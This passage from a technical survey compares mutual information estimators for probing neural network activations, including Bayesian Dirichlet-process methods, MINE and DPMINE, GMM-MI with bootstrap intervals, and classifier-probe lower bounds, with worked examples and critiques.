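6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, for instance 1,000 times. Report the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles of the results.

The paper's numbered steps draw the points from G, which would leave out the data. The formulas in its text use the posterior base distribution, so the G in the steps is probably a misprint.

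In simulations with k = 3, they compared the method with the weighted nearest-neighbour estimator of Berrett and Samworth. These are the averages over 1,000 samples of 50 points in four dimensions, in nats:

| Distribution | True value | Bayesian estimate | Mean squared error | Weighted estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, all coordinates correlated | 0.450 | 0.401 | 0.0362 | 0.397 | 0.2380 |
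| Normal, one correlated pair | 0.143 | 0.129 | 0.0124 | 0.091 | 0.2048 |
| Normal, independent | 0 | 0.053 | 0.0105 | −0.033 | 0.2069 |

In the first row, both methods underestimate by about 0.05 nats on average, so the Bayesian method is more accurate because its estimates vary less. Its typical error is about 0.19 nats, compared with 0.49 for the other estimator.

Part of this advantage comes from replacing negative values with zero. When Al-Labadi and colleagues kept negative values, their mean squared error roughly doubled in the first row, to 0.071, and rose from 0.0105 to 0.0465 in the last. The weighted estimator had no cut-off at zero, and its weights can add a lot of variance when there are only 50 points. An ordinary nearest-neighbour estimator with the same cut-off would have been a fairer comparison.

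When variables are independent, the cut-off biases the estimates upward, as it does for Ross's estimator. In the independent normal cases, the average estimates ranged from 0.047 to 0.084 nats. For two variables and 50 points, the Bayesian method averaged 0.059, while the weighted estimator averaged 0.008. Keeping estimates within the possible range, which Al-Labadi and colleagues count as an advantage, would be a drawback in a search through thousands of neurons.

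The estimates have a similar problem when dependence is weak. When the true MI of two variables was 0.066 nats, the estimates averaged 0.109 nats with 20 data points and 0.106 with 50, so the extra data hardly helped.

The prior has little effect as long as a is small. In a test with 30 points and a true value of 0.143, three different base distributions gave estimates between 0.140 and 0.148 at a = 0.05. A poor base distribution raised the estimate to 1.211 at a = 5 and to 1.801 at a = 10. That distribution was centred at 3 in every coordinate, while the data were centred at 0, and its coordinates had correlations of 0.9. Points drawn from it form a second cluster far from the data, so knowing any one coordinate helps to identify a point's cluster and therefore to predict its other coordinates.

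They also applied the method to four weather and operating variables from a power plant. Random samples of 20, 30 and 50 records gave estimates of 0.457, 0.481 and 0.482 nats, but all 9,568 records gave 0.779. The estimates from 30 and 50 records differed by only 0.001 nats, yet both were about 0.3 nats below the full-data estimate.

### Repeated points

The small value of a that protects the estimate from a bad prior creates another problem. With a = 0.05 and 50 inputs, each point drawn in step 2 has a 99.9% chance of being an exact copy of an observed input. If a point has at least three other copies of itself in the draw, its third-nearest neighbour is at distance zero, and the logarithm in the entropy formula is minus infinity. How often this happens depends on N:

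| Points drawn (N) | Share with a third neighbour at distance zero |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 7% |
| 200 | about 76% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |

A single such point makes the entropies of the vector and its coordinates minus infinity, so the difference between them is undefined. Duplicates cause the same problem in the ordinary bootstrap, but it is worse here because the method requires a large N.

Al-Labadi and colleagues report finite averages, so their code must have avoided these zeros. Neither this paper nor their earlier one, *A Test for Independence Via Bayesian Nonparametric Estimation of Mutual Information* (2020), mentions the zeros or gives the value of N. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the posterior base distribution is neither fully continuous nor fully discrete, and handles one step of a proof by dividing the space into small cells. But the proof also uses a limit for neighbour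 distances that holds only for continuous distributions. For a fixed sample, the estimated entropy should fall to minus infinity as N grows, instead of approaching a finite value.

Adding tiny noise, which works for ties in real activations, doesn't solve the problem here because each point's neighbours would still be copies of the same input, with the same label. For a concept label, the estimate would then approach H(C), the MI of the unsmoothed draws.

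Neither paper measures coverage. The later one reports the average and the mean squared error of the midpoint, although the same 1,000 results could give a 95% interval for each sample.

The earlier paper uses the method to test for independence by comparing how much probability the posterior and the prior put on MI values below 0.05 nats. A posterior-to-prior ratio above 1 counts as evidence for independence. With 50 points on a noisy circle, where the two coordinates are uncorrelated but clearly dependent, the average ratio was 0.19. With two correlated normal variables whose MI was 0.066 nats, it was 1.45, so on average the test favoured independence even though the variables were dependent. A neuron with that much information about a concept (0.095 bits) could be well worth finding.

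### Adapting the method to a concept label

Al-Labadi and colleagues estimate the dependence among all the coordinates of a vector, which is ordinary MI when there are two coordinates. Applied to the activations of a whole layer, their method would measure how strongly the neurons depend on each other, without using the concept label. Adding the label as another coordinate doesn't work, because a two-valued label has no density.

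MI with a label needs a different combination of entropies,

I(T;C) = H(T) − Σ p(c) H(T|c),

where H(T) and H(T|c) are now the differential entropies of all the activations and of those with label c. The following version is an adaptation, which neither paper contains.

The adaptation can avoid repeated points by leaving out step 2. As a approaches zero, the posterior becomes the Bayesian bootstrap, which draws random weights for the n observed inputs from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. Only the weights change, so no distance becomes zero unless the data contain ties.

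Let wᵢ be the weight of input i, let eᵢ be its term in the entropy formula for all activations, and let eᵢ′ be its term in the formula for its own label. The weighted estimate of H(T) is Σ wᵢeᵢ. For label c, p(c) is the total weight of the inputs with that label, and each of them has a weight of wᵢ/p(c) within the class. Multiplying the class's entropy by p(c) cancels the division, which leaves

Î(T;C) = Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − eᵢ′).

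Each draw is thus a weighted average of one contribution per input. The contributions from Ross's estimator, ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ψ(N_c) − ψ(m), are the better choice here because they use the same distance for both entropies.

In the earlier example with eight inputs, six of the contributions are 0.760 nats and the other two are −0.740 and −1.073. Their average is the earlier estimate of 0.343 nats. Under random weights, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the contributions divided by n + 1. This gives a standard deviation of √(0.528/9), or 0.24 nats, so eight inputs are too few for a precise estimate.

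Using the same weights in every entropy matters. Archer and colleagues examined estimators that combine separate Bayesian estimates of the entropies, each with its own prior. These priors contradict each other, so the result does not come from a posterior for the MI. In their example, a 3 × 3 table has 10 observations in the centre and one in each of the four adjoining cells. All three ways of combining the entropies give an MI between −0.05 and −0.07 bits for this table, whereas a posterior mean of the MI cannot be negative.

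The adaptation is easy to compute, but its interval is close to the estimate plus or minus 1.96 ordinary standard errors of the contributions. The adaptation keeps any bias in Ross's estimator and treats each input's contribution as fixed, although a new sample would change the neighbours as well as the weights. Its posterior is for a weighted average of contributions rather than for the mutual information itself, so an analyst should test the interval's coverage on simulated neurons before relying on it.

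### Dirichlet process mixtures

A Dirichlet process mixture smooths the draws by turning each point into a cluster. *Detecting Dependencies in Sparse, Multivariate Databases Using Probabilistic Programming and Non-parametric Bayes* (Saad and Mansinghka, 2016) uses such mixtures to obtain a posterior for MI directly. The model can combine different kinds of variables, so it can handle a continuous activation and a binary label.

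Each input belongs to a cluster. Before the model takes the input's values into account, the chance of joining an existing cluster is proportional to the number of inputs already in it, and the chance of starting a new one is proportional to a. Within a cluster, the activation might be normally distributed and the concept present with a fixed probability, independently of the activation. Any dependence between the two then comes from differences between clusters. The example neuron needs only two clusters, one centred at +1 where the concept is always present and one centred at −1 where it is always absent.

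Fitting the model produces many plausible versions of the mixture, each a draw from the posterior. For each version, the analyst simulates pairs of activation and label and averages

log p(t, c) − log p(t) − log p(c).

With enough simulated pairs, this average approaches the MI of that version, and the MI values from all the versions form the posterior. Because the densities are smooth, the MI doesn't automatically equal H(C), whereas it does with the raw Dirichlet process.

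Saad and Mansinghka use a prior called CrossCat, which sorts the variables into blocks and makes variables in different blocks exactly independent. The fraction of posterior draws that put the neuron and the concept in different blocks estimates the posterior probability that their MI is zero. Unlike the Dirichlet posterior for binned data, this posterior can produce an interval that includes zero. An analyst can also compute the probability that the MI is below some threshold, such as 0.1 nats.

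With 100 simulated data points, the posteriors from a Dirichlet process mixture correctly peaked at zero for independent variables. On a database of more than 300 economic and health indicators, with about 35% of the values missing, the full method found sensible relationships that simpler methods missed, and it rejected spurious ones that they reported. These experiments tested how well the method detects dependence, but not the coverage of its intervals. The intervals also depend on how well a modest number of clusters can describe the activations. For example, a neuron with many exact zeros needs a separate component for the spike at zero.

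Among the methods here, this is the most natural for one neuron and one concept, because its draws are values of the MI. Modelling the joint density is much harder for a whole layer. Bayesian probing is an alternative in that case, and models the label given the activations instead.

### The Donsker-Varadhan bound and MINE

Neural estimators avoid densities by training a network, called a critic, to tell true pairs of activation and label from pairs matched at random. They use a bound that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan derived. For any function f(t, c) for which the averages are finite,

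I(T;C) ≥ E_true[f] − log E_random[e^f],

where the first average is over true pairs and the second over pairs in which the label comes from a different, randomly chosen input.

Multiplying the probability of each random pair by e^f, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives a new joint distribution q. The MI minus the bound is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true joint distribution to q, which is never negative, so the bound never exceeds the MI. The two are equal when f equals log [f(t|c)/f(t)], up to an added constant.

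For the example neuron, the label u is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and the true MI is 0.337 nats. A critic that multiplies the activation t by the label, f = tu, gives a bound of only 0.066 nats. Scaling it to f = 0.52tu raises the bound to 0.255 nats, the highest value for any multiple of tu. The critic f = −log(1 + e^(−2tu)) reaches the full 0.337 nats.

Mohamed Ishmael Belghazi and colleagues introduced mutual information neural estimation (MINE) in 2018. It trains a neural network as the critic to make the bound as high as possible. The method uses sample averages in place of the true ones and creates the random pairs by shuffling one of the variables.

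With sample averages, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to lie below the true MI. Suppose a balanced concept is unrelated to a neuron, and a large critic network memorises the label of every training input. The critic can output 0 for each correct pair and a very negative number for each wrong one. About half of the shuffled pairs are correct, so the estimate is about 0 − log(1/2), or 0.693 nats, which is the highest MI any neuron could have with the concept. Evaluating the critic on new inputs exposes this error, but a poorly trained critic can still give an estimate that is much too low.

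### Dirichlet weights in the training loss

MINE's estimates can also jump about during training, especially when each step uses only a few inputs. Fazeliasl, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Robust Mutual Information Estimation*, reduce these fluctuations with a method called DPMINE. Instead of giving observed pairs equal weight, they draw N points from the posterior base distribution of a Dirichlet process, together with random weights Jᵢ. The critic then maximises

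Σ Jᵢ f(true pair i) − log Σ Jᵢ e^f(random pair i).

The base distribution is normal, with the mean and covariance of the sample. The value of a is chosen by maximising a likelihood, so the prior may have more influence than it does at a = 0.05.

In tests with samples of 16 and between 2 and 1,000 dimensions, DPMINE's estimates converged better and fluctuated less than MINE's. DPMINE took 42 seconds for 500 passes through the data, while MINE took 5 seconds. One test estimated the MI between a vector of independent signs and a noisy copy of it. With 1,000 dimensions, the true MI is more than 900 bits, so the test has little bearing on a concept that carries at most 1 bit.

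Fazeliasl and colleagues also prove that, for a given critic and in the limit of large samples, the average of their loss is at least as high as the Donsker-Varadhan bound. They describe this as a tighter bound on the MI. The proof uses the fact that random weights lower the average logarithm of a sum, which the loss subtracts. In a small sample, this effect can push the average above the true MI. The effect disappears as the sample grows, and their own consistency theorem shows that the maximised bounds converge to the same value. The stability in their experiments is a better argument for the method than this theorem.

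Lower variance during training also doesn't provide a posterior interval for the MI, because the training curves only show how much the estimate moves as the critic learns. An estimate could settle and still be far from the true MI because the 16 inputs were unusual. To get a posterior interval, the analyst would have to hold one draw of points and weights fixed, train a critic on it until the estimate settled, and then start again with another draw. At 42 seconds each, 1,000 draws would take nearly 12 hours for a single neuron and concept.

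The discreteness of the Dirichlet process would still be a problem. Given enough capacity and training, a critic could learn the label of every point in a draw, and the estimated MI would equal H(C) each time. The spread of the estimates would depend partly on when the analyst stopped training.

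## Gaussian mixture estimators with bootstrap intervals

The ordinary bootstrap fails for nearest-neighbour estimators because a duplicated input has a neighbour at distance zero. An estimator that fits a smooth density to the data can use the bootstrap because it doesn't use distances between inputs. *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (posted in 2022, revised in 2023) describes one such estimator, GMM-MI, which Davide Piras and colleagues built to interpret what neural networks have learned.

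A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) is a weighted sum of normal distributions, called components. For an activation T and a continuous quantity Y, such as the film-review rating from earlier, the density with c components is

f(t, y) = w₁ N(t, y | μ₁, S₁) + … + w_c N(t, y | μ_c, S_c),

where wᵢ, μᵢ and Sᵢ are the weight, mean and covariance matrix of component i. The densities of T alone and Y alone are then mixtures too, with the same weights. One fit therefore supplies every density in the definition of MI.

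### The algorithm

GMM-MI works as follows:

1. Start with c = 1 component and several random initialisations.
2. Split the data into k parts, or folds. Fit each initialisation to all folds but one, and measure the log-likelihood of the remaining fold. Repeat until each fold has been the remaining one.
3. Keep the initialisation with the highest average log-likelihood on the held-out folds, and store the parameters from its best single fold.
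4. Add a component and repeat steps 1 to 3. Stop when the held-out log-likelihood improves by less than a small threshold.
5. Draw a bootstrap sample and fit a mixture with the chosen c to it, starting from the stored parameters. Repeat this 50 or 100 times.
6. For each fitted mixture, simulate a large number M of pairs (t, y) and average ln [f(t, y) / (f(t) f(y))]. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the mixture's MI.
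7. Report the mean and standard deviation of these MI values.

Several initialisations are needed because the fitting method, expectation-maximisation, can stop at a local optimum. Adding components nearly always improves the fit to the training data, so held-out data are also needed. *Exploring the link between galaxy assembly and dark matter halo assembly* (2025), which applies GMM-MI to galaxies, also uses the held-out likelihood. It mentions that the software also offers the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalise extra components directly.

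By default, the search stops the first time an extra component does not help, even if two extra components would have helped. A setting called patience makes it continue longer.

The simulation in step 6 adds noise. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.6, the logarithm in that step has a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, so with M = 100,000 pairs the simulation error is about 0.6/√100,000, or 0.002 nats. This is negligible compared with the sampling error from a few hundred inputs. With 20,000 inputs, however, the sampling error is only about 0.004 nats, so the analyst should increase M.

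The bootstrap in step 5 keeps c fixed and starts every fit from the same parameters. The standard deviation therefore leaves out uncertainty about the number of components and about whether another starting point would have led to a different fit.

### The version for concept labels

A concept label has no density, so the analyst fits a separate mixture f(t|c) to the activations with each label. For a categorical factor with v values, Piras and colleagues use

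I(T;C) = (1/v) Σ_c ∫ f(t|c) [ln f(t|c) − ln ((1/v) Σ_j f(t|j))] dt.

The factors 1/v are correct only if every value is equally common. This is true of the synthetic images in the study, but seldom of human-labelled concepts.

The version for unequal frequencies follows from the general definition,

I(T;Y) = ∫∫ f(t|y) p(y) ln [f(t|y) / f(t)] dt dy.

If label c has probability p_c, then p(y) is a sum of spikes, p(y) = Σ p_c δ(y − c), where the Dirac delta δ is zero everywhere except at 0 and has a total area of 1. Integrating over y picks out the labels and leaves

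I(T;C) = Σ_c p_c ∫ f(t|c) [ln f(t|c) − ln f(t)] dt, with f(t) = Σ_j p_j f(t|j).

Setting every p_c to 1/v gives the published formula. To compute the general formula, the analyst simulates activations from each label's mixture, averages the bracketed term for each label, and weights the averages by p_c.

The weights matter a lot for rare concepts. For the example neuron and a concept with 1% prevalence, the equal-frequency formula would give 0.486 bits. The true MI is about 0.027 bits, and the concept's entropy is only 0.081 bits.

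With the correct weights, the estimate can't exceed the H(C) calculated from those weights. The mixture f(t) always includes the term p_c f(t|c), so no simulated activation can contribute more than −ln p_c. Ross's estimator can exceed H(C), but only slightly.

If the analyst sampled inputs at random, the bootstrap should resample from all of them and recompute the prevalence p_c each time, so that the standard deviation includes uncertainty in p_c. If the analyst fixed in advance how many inputs have the concept, the bootstrap should resample separately within each label. Both the bootstrap samples and the folds should again keep each document whole.

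### Why duplicated inputs do little harm

Expectation-maximisation alternates between calculating the probability that each component produced each input and recalculating each component's weight, mean and covariance as averages over the inputs, weighted by those probabilities. An input that appears twice in a bootstrap sample counts twice in these averages. With a few hundred inputs and a few broad components, resampling moves the fitted curves slightly, about as much as drawing a fresh sample would.

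The PyPI page for *GMM-MI* gives an example with 200 pairs from a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, whose true MI is 0.22 nats. Fifty bootstrap samples yield 0.21 ± 0.04 nats. The error bar is about right, because large-sample theory gives a standard deviation of 0.6/√200, or 0.042 nats.

Copies can still distort a mixture if one of its components shrinks onto a single input. The likelihood grows without limit as that component narrows, so the software adds a small constant to every variance to keep it above zero. Cross-validation provides better protection, because a component that covers one input does not improve the fit to the held-out fold. This works only if the held-out fold contains no copies of the inputs used for fitting. GMM-MI meets that condition by choosing the number of components on the original data, before any resampling. Repeating the choice inside each bootstrap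 sample would put copies of the same input in both the fitting and held-out data, and would tend to select too many components.

### Bias and scatter

Piras and colleagues checked GMM-MI's error bars on simulated data and found them statistically correct.

When a mixture is the right model, theory predicts both the bias and the scatter. For a single normal component and a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.6/√N. The fit to the original data is too high by about 1/(2N) on average, because chance patterns in the sample look like dependence. Resampling adds the same amount again, so the mean over bootstrap samples, which GMM-MI reports, is too high by about 1/N:

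| Sample size | Standard deviation (nats) | Bias of the reported mean (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.0005 |
| 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.00005 |

The bias shrinks faster than the standard deviation as the sample grows, so the intervals are more trustworthy for larger samples. An analyst can also remove most of the bias by doubling the estimate fitted to the original data and subtracting the bootstrap mean, which cancels the leading error. The software returns the original-data estimate when the number of bootstrap samples is set to zero.

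The correction matters most for neurons unrelated to the concept. With one two-parameter normal curve per label and 200 inputs, the reported mean is about 0.01 nats when the true MI is zero. Extra components raise this figure. Apart from simulation noise, estimates from individual bootstrap samples are never negative, so their distribution near zero is lopsided and an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations describes it poorly. A permutation test is a better guide when the estimates are near zero.

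The simulated data suited GMM-MI, as they included samples drawn from Gaussian mixtures, the form the model assumes. Piras and colleagues also compared GMM-MI with KSG at k = 1 and with MINE, the neural estimator described earlier, on 200 pairs from a normal distribution and two skewed ones. They first took logarithms of the skewed variables, which leaves the true MI unchanged but makes the densities easier to fit. GMM-MI agreed well with the true values and took 0.7 to 2.2 seconds to produce a full distribution of MI. A single estimate took 0.002 seconds with KSG and almost 3 seconds with MINE.

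They describe KSG as biased at some settings, such as a correlation of about 0.4. But each setting has only one KSG estimate, and in Holmes and Nemenman's simulations, estimates with k = 1 and 200 pairs scatter by about 0.08 nats, so some of the apparent bias may be scatter.

### Six latent variables and six factors

The main case study uses 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 synthetic images of an object in a room. Six factors completely determine each image. Piras and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on these images. One of its two networks compresses each image into six numbers, called latent variables, and the other reconstructs the image from them. The training encouraged the latent variables to be independent of one another.

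They then encoded 48,000 test images and estimated the MI between every latent variable and every factor. The table compares the most informative latent variable for each factor with the factor's entropy:

| Factor | Possible values | Entropy (nats) | Highest MI with a latent variable (nats) | Share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor hue | 10 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 99% |
| Wall hue | 10 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 99% |
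| Object hue | 10 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 96% |
| Orientation | 15 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 72% |
| Scale | 8 | 2.08 | 0.49 | 24% |
| Shape | 4 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 21% |

The three hues and the orientation each have their own latent variable, whose MI with every other factor is below 0.01 nats. The orientation's latent variable matches it less closely than those for the hues, leaving about 0.75 nats of uncertainty, roughly as much as a choice between two equally likely orientations.

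Scale and shape are entangled. The fourth latent variable has the highest MI with both, and the second has a little with each, 0.05 nats for scale and 0.07 for shape. The second and fourth are the only latent variables with noticeable MI between them, 0.04 ± 0.01 nats, while every other pair has less than 0.0001 nats. Each latent variable alone has less than a quarter of the information about scale or shape. The second and fourth together may have much more, as the earlier pair of neurons with correlated noise did, but estimating MI for one latent variable at a time can't show whether they do.

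Sampling error can't explain the pattern. With 48,000 images, an estimate would have a standard error of only about 0.005 nats even if the standard deviation across images were 1 nat. But the estimates describe only this one trained network, since retraining could arrange the factors differently.

This network is also unusually well suited to a smooth density model. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a normal distribution, and Piras and colleagues sampled one point from it. This sampling adds noise that ordinary neurons don't have. The noise is part of the network, and therefore of the estimand, and it smooths the distribution of activations before any mixture is fitted.

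Their other two cases use physical data, and both show the effect of poorly chosen smoothing. For 4,332 simulated dark matter halos, they compared GMM-MI with kernel density estimates, which place a small bump of fixed width on each data point. GMM-MI agreed with the estimates from narrower bumps where MI was high and from wider bumps where it was low, so no single width would have worked in both situations.

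A comparison of GMM-MI with histograms used about 7,000 spectra of real stars and 40 bins per variable. One latent variable had high MI with the star's radial velocity, 1.51 nats by GMM-MI and 1.22 by histogram. Another had almost the same MI with temperature (1.33 nats) as with mass (1.32). The thickness of air that the starlight crossed had low MI with every latent variable, 0.03 to 0.05 nats by GMM-MI and 0.06 to 0.10 by histogram. The standard approximation for the bias of a 40 × 40 table with 7,000 entries is 39²/14,000, or 0.11 nats, so these low histogram values are probably all bias.

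### Later uses

Astronomers have been the main users of GMM-MI since then. *QUEST (Quasar Unsupervised Encoder and Synthesis Tool)* (2025) applies it to the latent variables of a model of quasar spectra. In *ΛCDM and early dark energy in latent space* (2025), five latent variables are enough to describe the temperature pattern of the cosmic microwave background, and MI helps identify what each one represents.

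Van den Bussche, Deger and colleagues (2026), in *pop-cosmos*, compressed simulated galaxy spectra into five latent variables. They estimated the conditional MI between each latent variable and the brightness at each wavelength, given the other four, to measure what that variable adds to the rest. This involves densities over up to six variables instead of two. The same calculation could show whether a neuron adds anything about a concept to what other neurons already provide. They also estimated ordinary MI for galaxy properties, with uncertainties all below 0.01 nats.

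Small samples and rescaling can make such results hard to compare. In *OCCAMS*, Mandal, Shah and colleagues (2026) used 200 samples and divided every estimate by the maximum MI they considered reachable from that sample size. They warn that the results are not on the same scale as values in nats. Using all of their about 20,000 test spectra would have cut the standard errors by a factor of ten.

### Activations that a mixture fits badly

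The bootstrap measures how much the fitted mixture varies between samples. If the mixture has the wrong shape, every bootstrap sample produces nearly the same wrong shape, so the interval is narrow around the wrong value.

After ReLU sets its negative activations to zero, the example neuron has a true MI of 0.427 bits. Its activations have a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.87 when the concept is present, and 0.08 and 0.26 when it is absent. Fitting a normal distribution to each group gives an MI of about 0.52 bits. This is more than the 0.486 bits the neuron had before ReLU, even though ReLU cannot add information. With 20,000 inputs, the bootstrap standard deviation would be around 0.01 bits, so the interval would clearly exclude the true value.

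Adding components can improve or worsen the estimate. If each label's mixture has an equally narrow component exactly at zero, the heights of the two spikes have the right ratio and the estimate is good. But if the concept is rare, its mixture may have too few inputs to justify a separate component at zero. An activation of zero then implies, under the fitted mixtures, that the concept is almost certainly absent. In the balanced example, a spike in only one of the two mixtures would raise the estimate to at least 0.67 bits.

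The width of such a spike depends on the constant that the software adds to each variance. The default of 10⁻¹⁵ allows a standard deviation as small as 0.00000003, and the 10⁻⁵ that Van den Bussche and colleagues used raises this minimum to 0.003. These minimums are in the units of the activation, so the analyst should standardise activations first.

It is safer to take the zeros out of the density altogether. Let B record whether the neuron is active, meaning that its activation is above zero. Then

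I(T;C) = I(B;C) + P(active) × I(T;C | active).

The first term needs only a 2 × 2 table of counts, while the second needs a mixture fitted to the nonzero activations. For the example neuron, the terms are 0.369 and 0.058 bits, for a total of 0.427. A sparse autoencoder's feature is zero on most inputs, so the first term would often make up most of the total and the mixture would have little effect on the estimate. Each bootstrap replicate should resample the inputs once and recompute both terms from that sample.

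Hard limits on activations cause a milder version of the problem. A tanh neuron's activation can't exceed 1, but a normal component near 1 puts some of its probability above it. Transforming the activations to remove the limit leaves the true MI unchanged and usually improves the fit.

Even with thorough checks, estimating MI from a finite sample requires assuming some smoothness. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025), which uses Gaussian mixtures to estimate MI between whole vectors of activations, cites a proof of this. It also notes that mixtures can approximate any continuous distribution, but this is guaranteed only if they can have as many components as necessary, which a search that stops at three or four does not allow. For the neuron with 500 narrow bands, such a search would probably stop at one component per label and report an MI near zero.

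### From one neuron to many

The published tests of GMM-MI use pairs of single numbers. For a vector of d activations, each Gaussian component has d means and d(d + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances. That is 65 parameters per component for 10 neurons and 296,064 for 768 neurons, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model.

With one normal component per label and no relationship between activations and concept, the fit to N inputs has a bias of about (number of parameters)/(2N) nats, and the bootstrap mean has twice that. For 10 neurons and 2,000 inputs, the bias of the bootstrap mean is about 0.03 nats. For 768 neurons, keeping that bias to 0.01 nats would take about 30 million inputs. At that size, a label with 768 inputs or fewer has a singular covariance matrix, and the result depends on the constant added to the variances.

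Ignoring the covariances would reduce the count to 1,536 parameters per component, but it would discard information that only combinations of neurons carry. For the earlier two-neuron layer with correlated noise, the estimate would be 0.486 bits instead of 0.72.

Piras and colleagues planned to replace mixtures with normalizing flows, networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible steps. Other groups have since built flow-based estimators. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) uses flows to model one variable given the other, and *FMMI* (2025) learns a flow that turns the joint distribution into the one that would hold if the variables were independent. Both methods are designed for high-dimensional data.

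Bootstrapping takes much more computation with flows, because each bootstrap sample requires training the flow again. *MIST* (2025) calls this computation prohibitive and instead trains a single network to predict the MI directly from a data set, along with quantiles that serve as an interval. Even mixtures become slow in a large search. At about 10 seconds per pair, the typical time on Piras and colleagues' 40-core machine, pairing 2,304 neurons with 100 concepts would take nearly 27 days.

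A Bayesian fit is another way to avoid the bootstrap. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) fits a sparse Gaussian mixture and takes a credible interval from the posterior, as Saad and Mansinghka's method can. In one of its simulated examples, the posterior was concentrated around the true MI. The interval still depends on the mixture describing the data well, so the clipped neuron's zeros would need the same separate treatment.

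## Estimating the information in a whole layer with a trained classifier

A Gaussian mixture needs about 300,000 parameters per component to describe a layer of 768 neurons, but most of that description is irrelevant to the concept. In I(T;C) = H(C) − H(C|T), the first term depends on the label's overall probability, and the second depends on its probability at each activation, weighted by the distribution of activations. Averaging over inputs applies this weighting automatically. An analyst can therefore train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations instead of estimating their density. A linear probe for 768 neurons has only 769 parameters.

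A probe also has a simpler task than a neural critic. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) reports that the critic used by MINE failed tests against a known MI at 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions.

### From a probe's loss to a lower bound

Let q(c|t) be the probability the probe assigns to label c at activation t, and p(c|t) the true probability. The probe's loss on an input is −ln q(c|t), where c is the input's actual label. The loss is 0.105 nats if the probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 nats if it assigns 0.1. The average loss over unseen inputs is the cross-entropy.

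Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, relate this loss to MI by splitting it in two:

−ln q(c|t) = −ln p(c|t) + ln [p(c|t) / q(c|t)].

Averaged over true pairs of activation and label, the first term on the right is H(C|T). The second is the average of D(T), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the probe's. Subtracting both from H(C) gives

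H(C) − cross-entropy = I(T;C) − E[D(T)] ≤ I(T;C).

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only where the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The estimate is therefore lower than the true MI by the average divergence. This holds only for unseen inputs, because a probe that has memorised its training labels has almost no loss on the training data.

### Overconfidence and recalibration

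For the example neuron with means of ±1, the true probability of the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−2t)). These probes have the right form, but most have the wrong slope in place of the 2:

| Slope | Accuracy | Mean loss (nats) | MI estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.407 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.356 | 0.337 |
| 6 | 84.1% | 0.566 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 84.1% | 0.873 | −0.180 |

All four probes predict the same labels, but the steeper ones assign them too high a probability. When the concept is present at an activation of −1, the probe with slope 10 has a loss of 10 nats. A probe that always predicted 50% would have a loss of only 0.693 nats. Enough errors of this kind make the mutual information estimate negative.

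This also happens with real networks. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), probes on some layers of a language model before fine-tuning had a higher loss than a uniform guess. The best constant guess does at least as well as a uniform one, so an MI estimate from those probes would have been negative.

Recalibration removes much of the problem. Temperature scaling multiplies the probe's log-odds by one number, chosen to minimise the loss on data separate from the training and test sets. Multiplying the last probe's log-odds by 0.2 restores the correct slope and the full 0.337 nats.

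*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the probe's output would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. For the logarithmic loss, the refinement error is H(C | q(T)), the uncertainty about the label given the probe's output. A perfectly recalibrated probe therefore gives I(q(T);C), and the remaining gap to I(T;C) is information lost in the probe's output. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, a probe that read only neuron A could reach at most 0.486 bits after recalibration, although the pair carries 0.72 bits.

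The two errors also reach their minimum at different times during training. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then recalibrating the probe.

Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong prevalence. Suppose the analyst trains the probe on a balanced sample, but the concept is present in 1% of test inputs. Even with the correct slope, the probe's loss is 0.356 nats, while H(C) is 0.056 nats, so the estimate is −0.300 nats. Platt scaling, which fits a constant as well as a slope, would subtract about 4.6 from the log-odds and recover the true MI of 0.019 nats.

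### An interval for the bound

Suppose a concept is present in half of all inputs, and a recalibrated probe has a mean loss of 0.45 nats on 2,000 held-out inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.60. H(C) is 0.693 nats, so the estimate is 0.693 − 0.450 = 0.243 nats, or 0.351 bits. The standard error is 0.60/√2,000 = 0.0134 nats, which gives a 95% interval of 0.217 to 0.269 nats.

The interval accounts for the randomness in drawing test inputs for this fixed probe. If the analyst kept the probe and drew many new test sets, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain H(C) minus the probe's expected loss. The true MI is higher than this difference by the average divergence, so it could easily lie above 0.269.

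Only the lower end of the interval constrains the MI, because the probe provides no upper limit below H(C). An analyst can therefore put the whole 5% error on that side. With 95% confidence, the layer has at least 0.243 − 1.645 × 0.0134 ≈ 0.221 nats (0.319 bits) of information about the concept.

If the prevalence is unknown, the interval also needs to reflect its uncertainty. For each of the n test inputs, the analyst can compute ln q(c|t) − ln p̂(c), where p̂(c) is the share of test inputs with that label. The mean of these differences is the MI estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. Taking p̂ from the training set instead would raise the estimate, because the test set's own prevalence is the constant prediction with the lowest loss on the test set.

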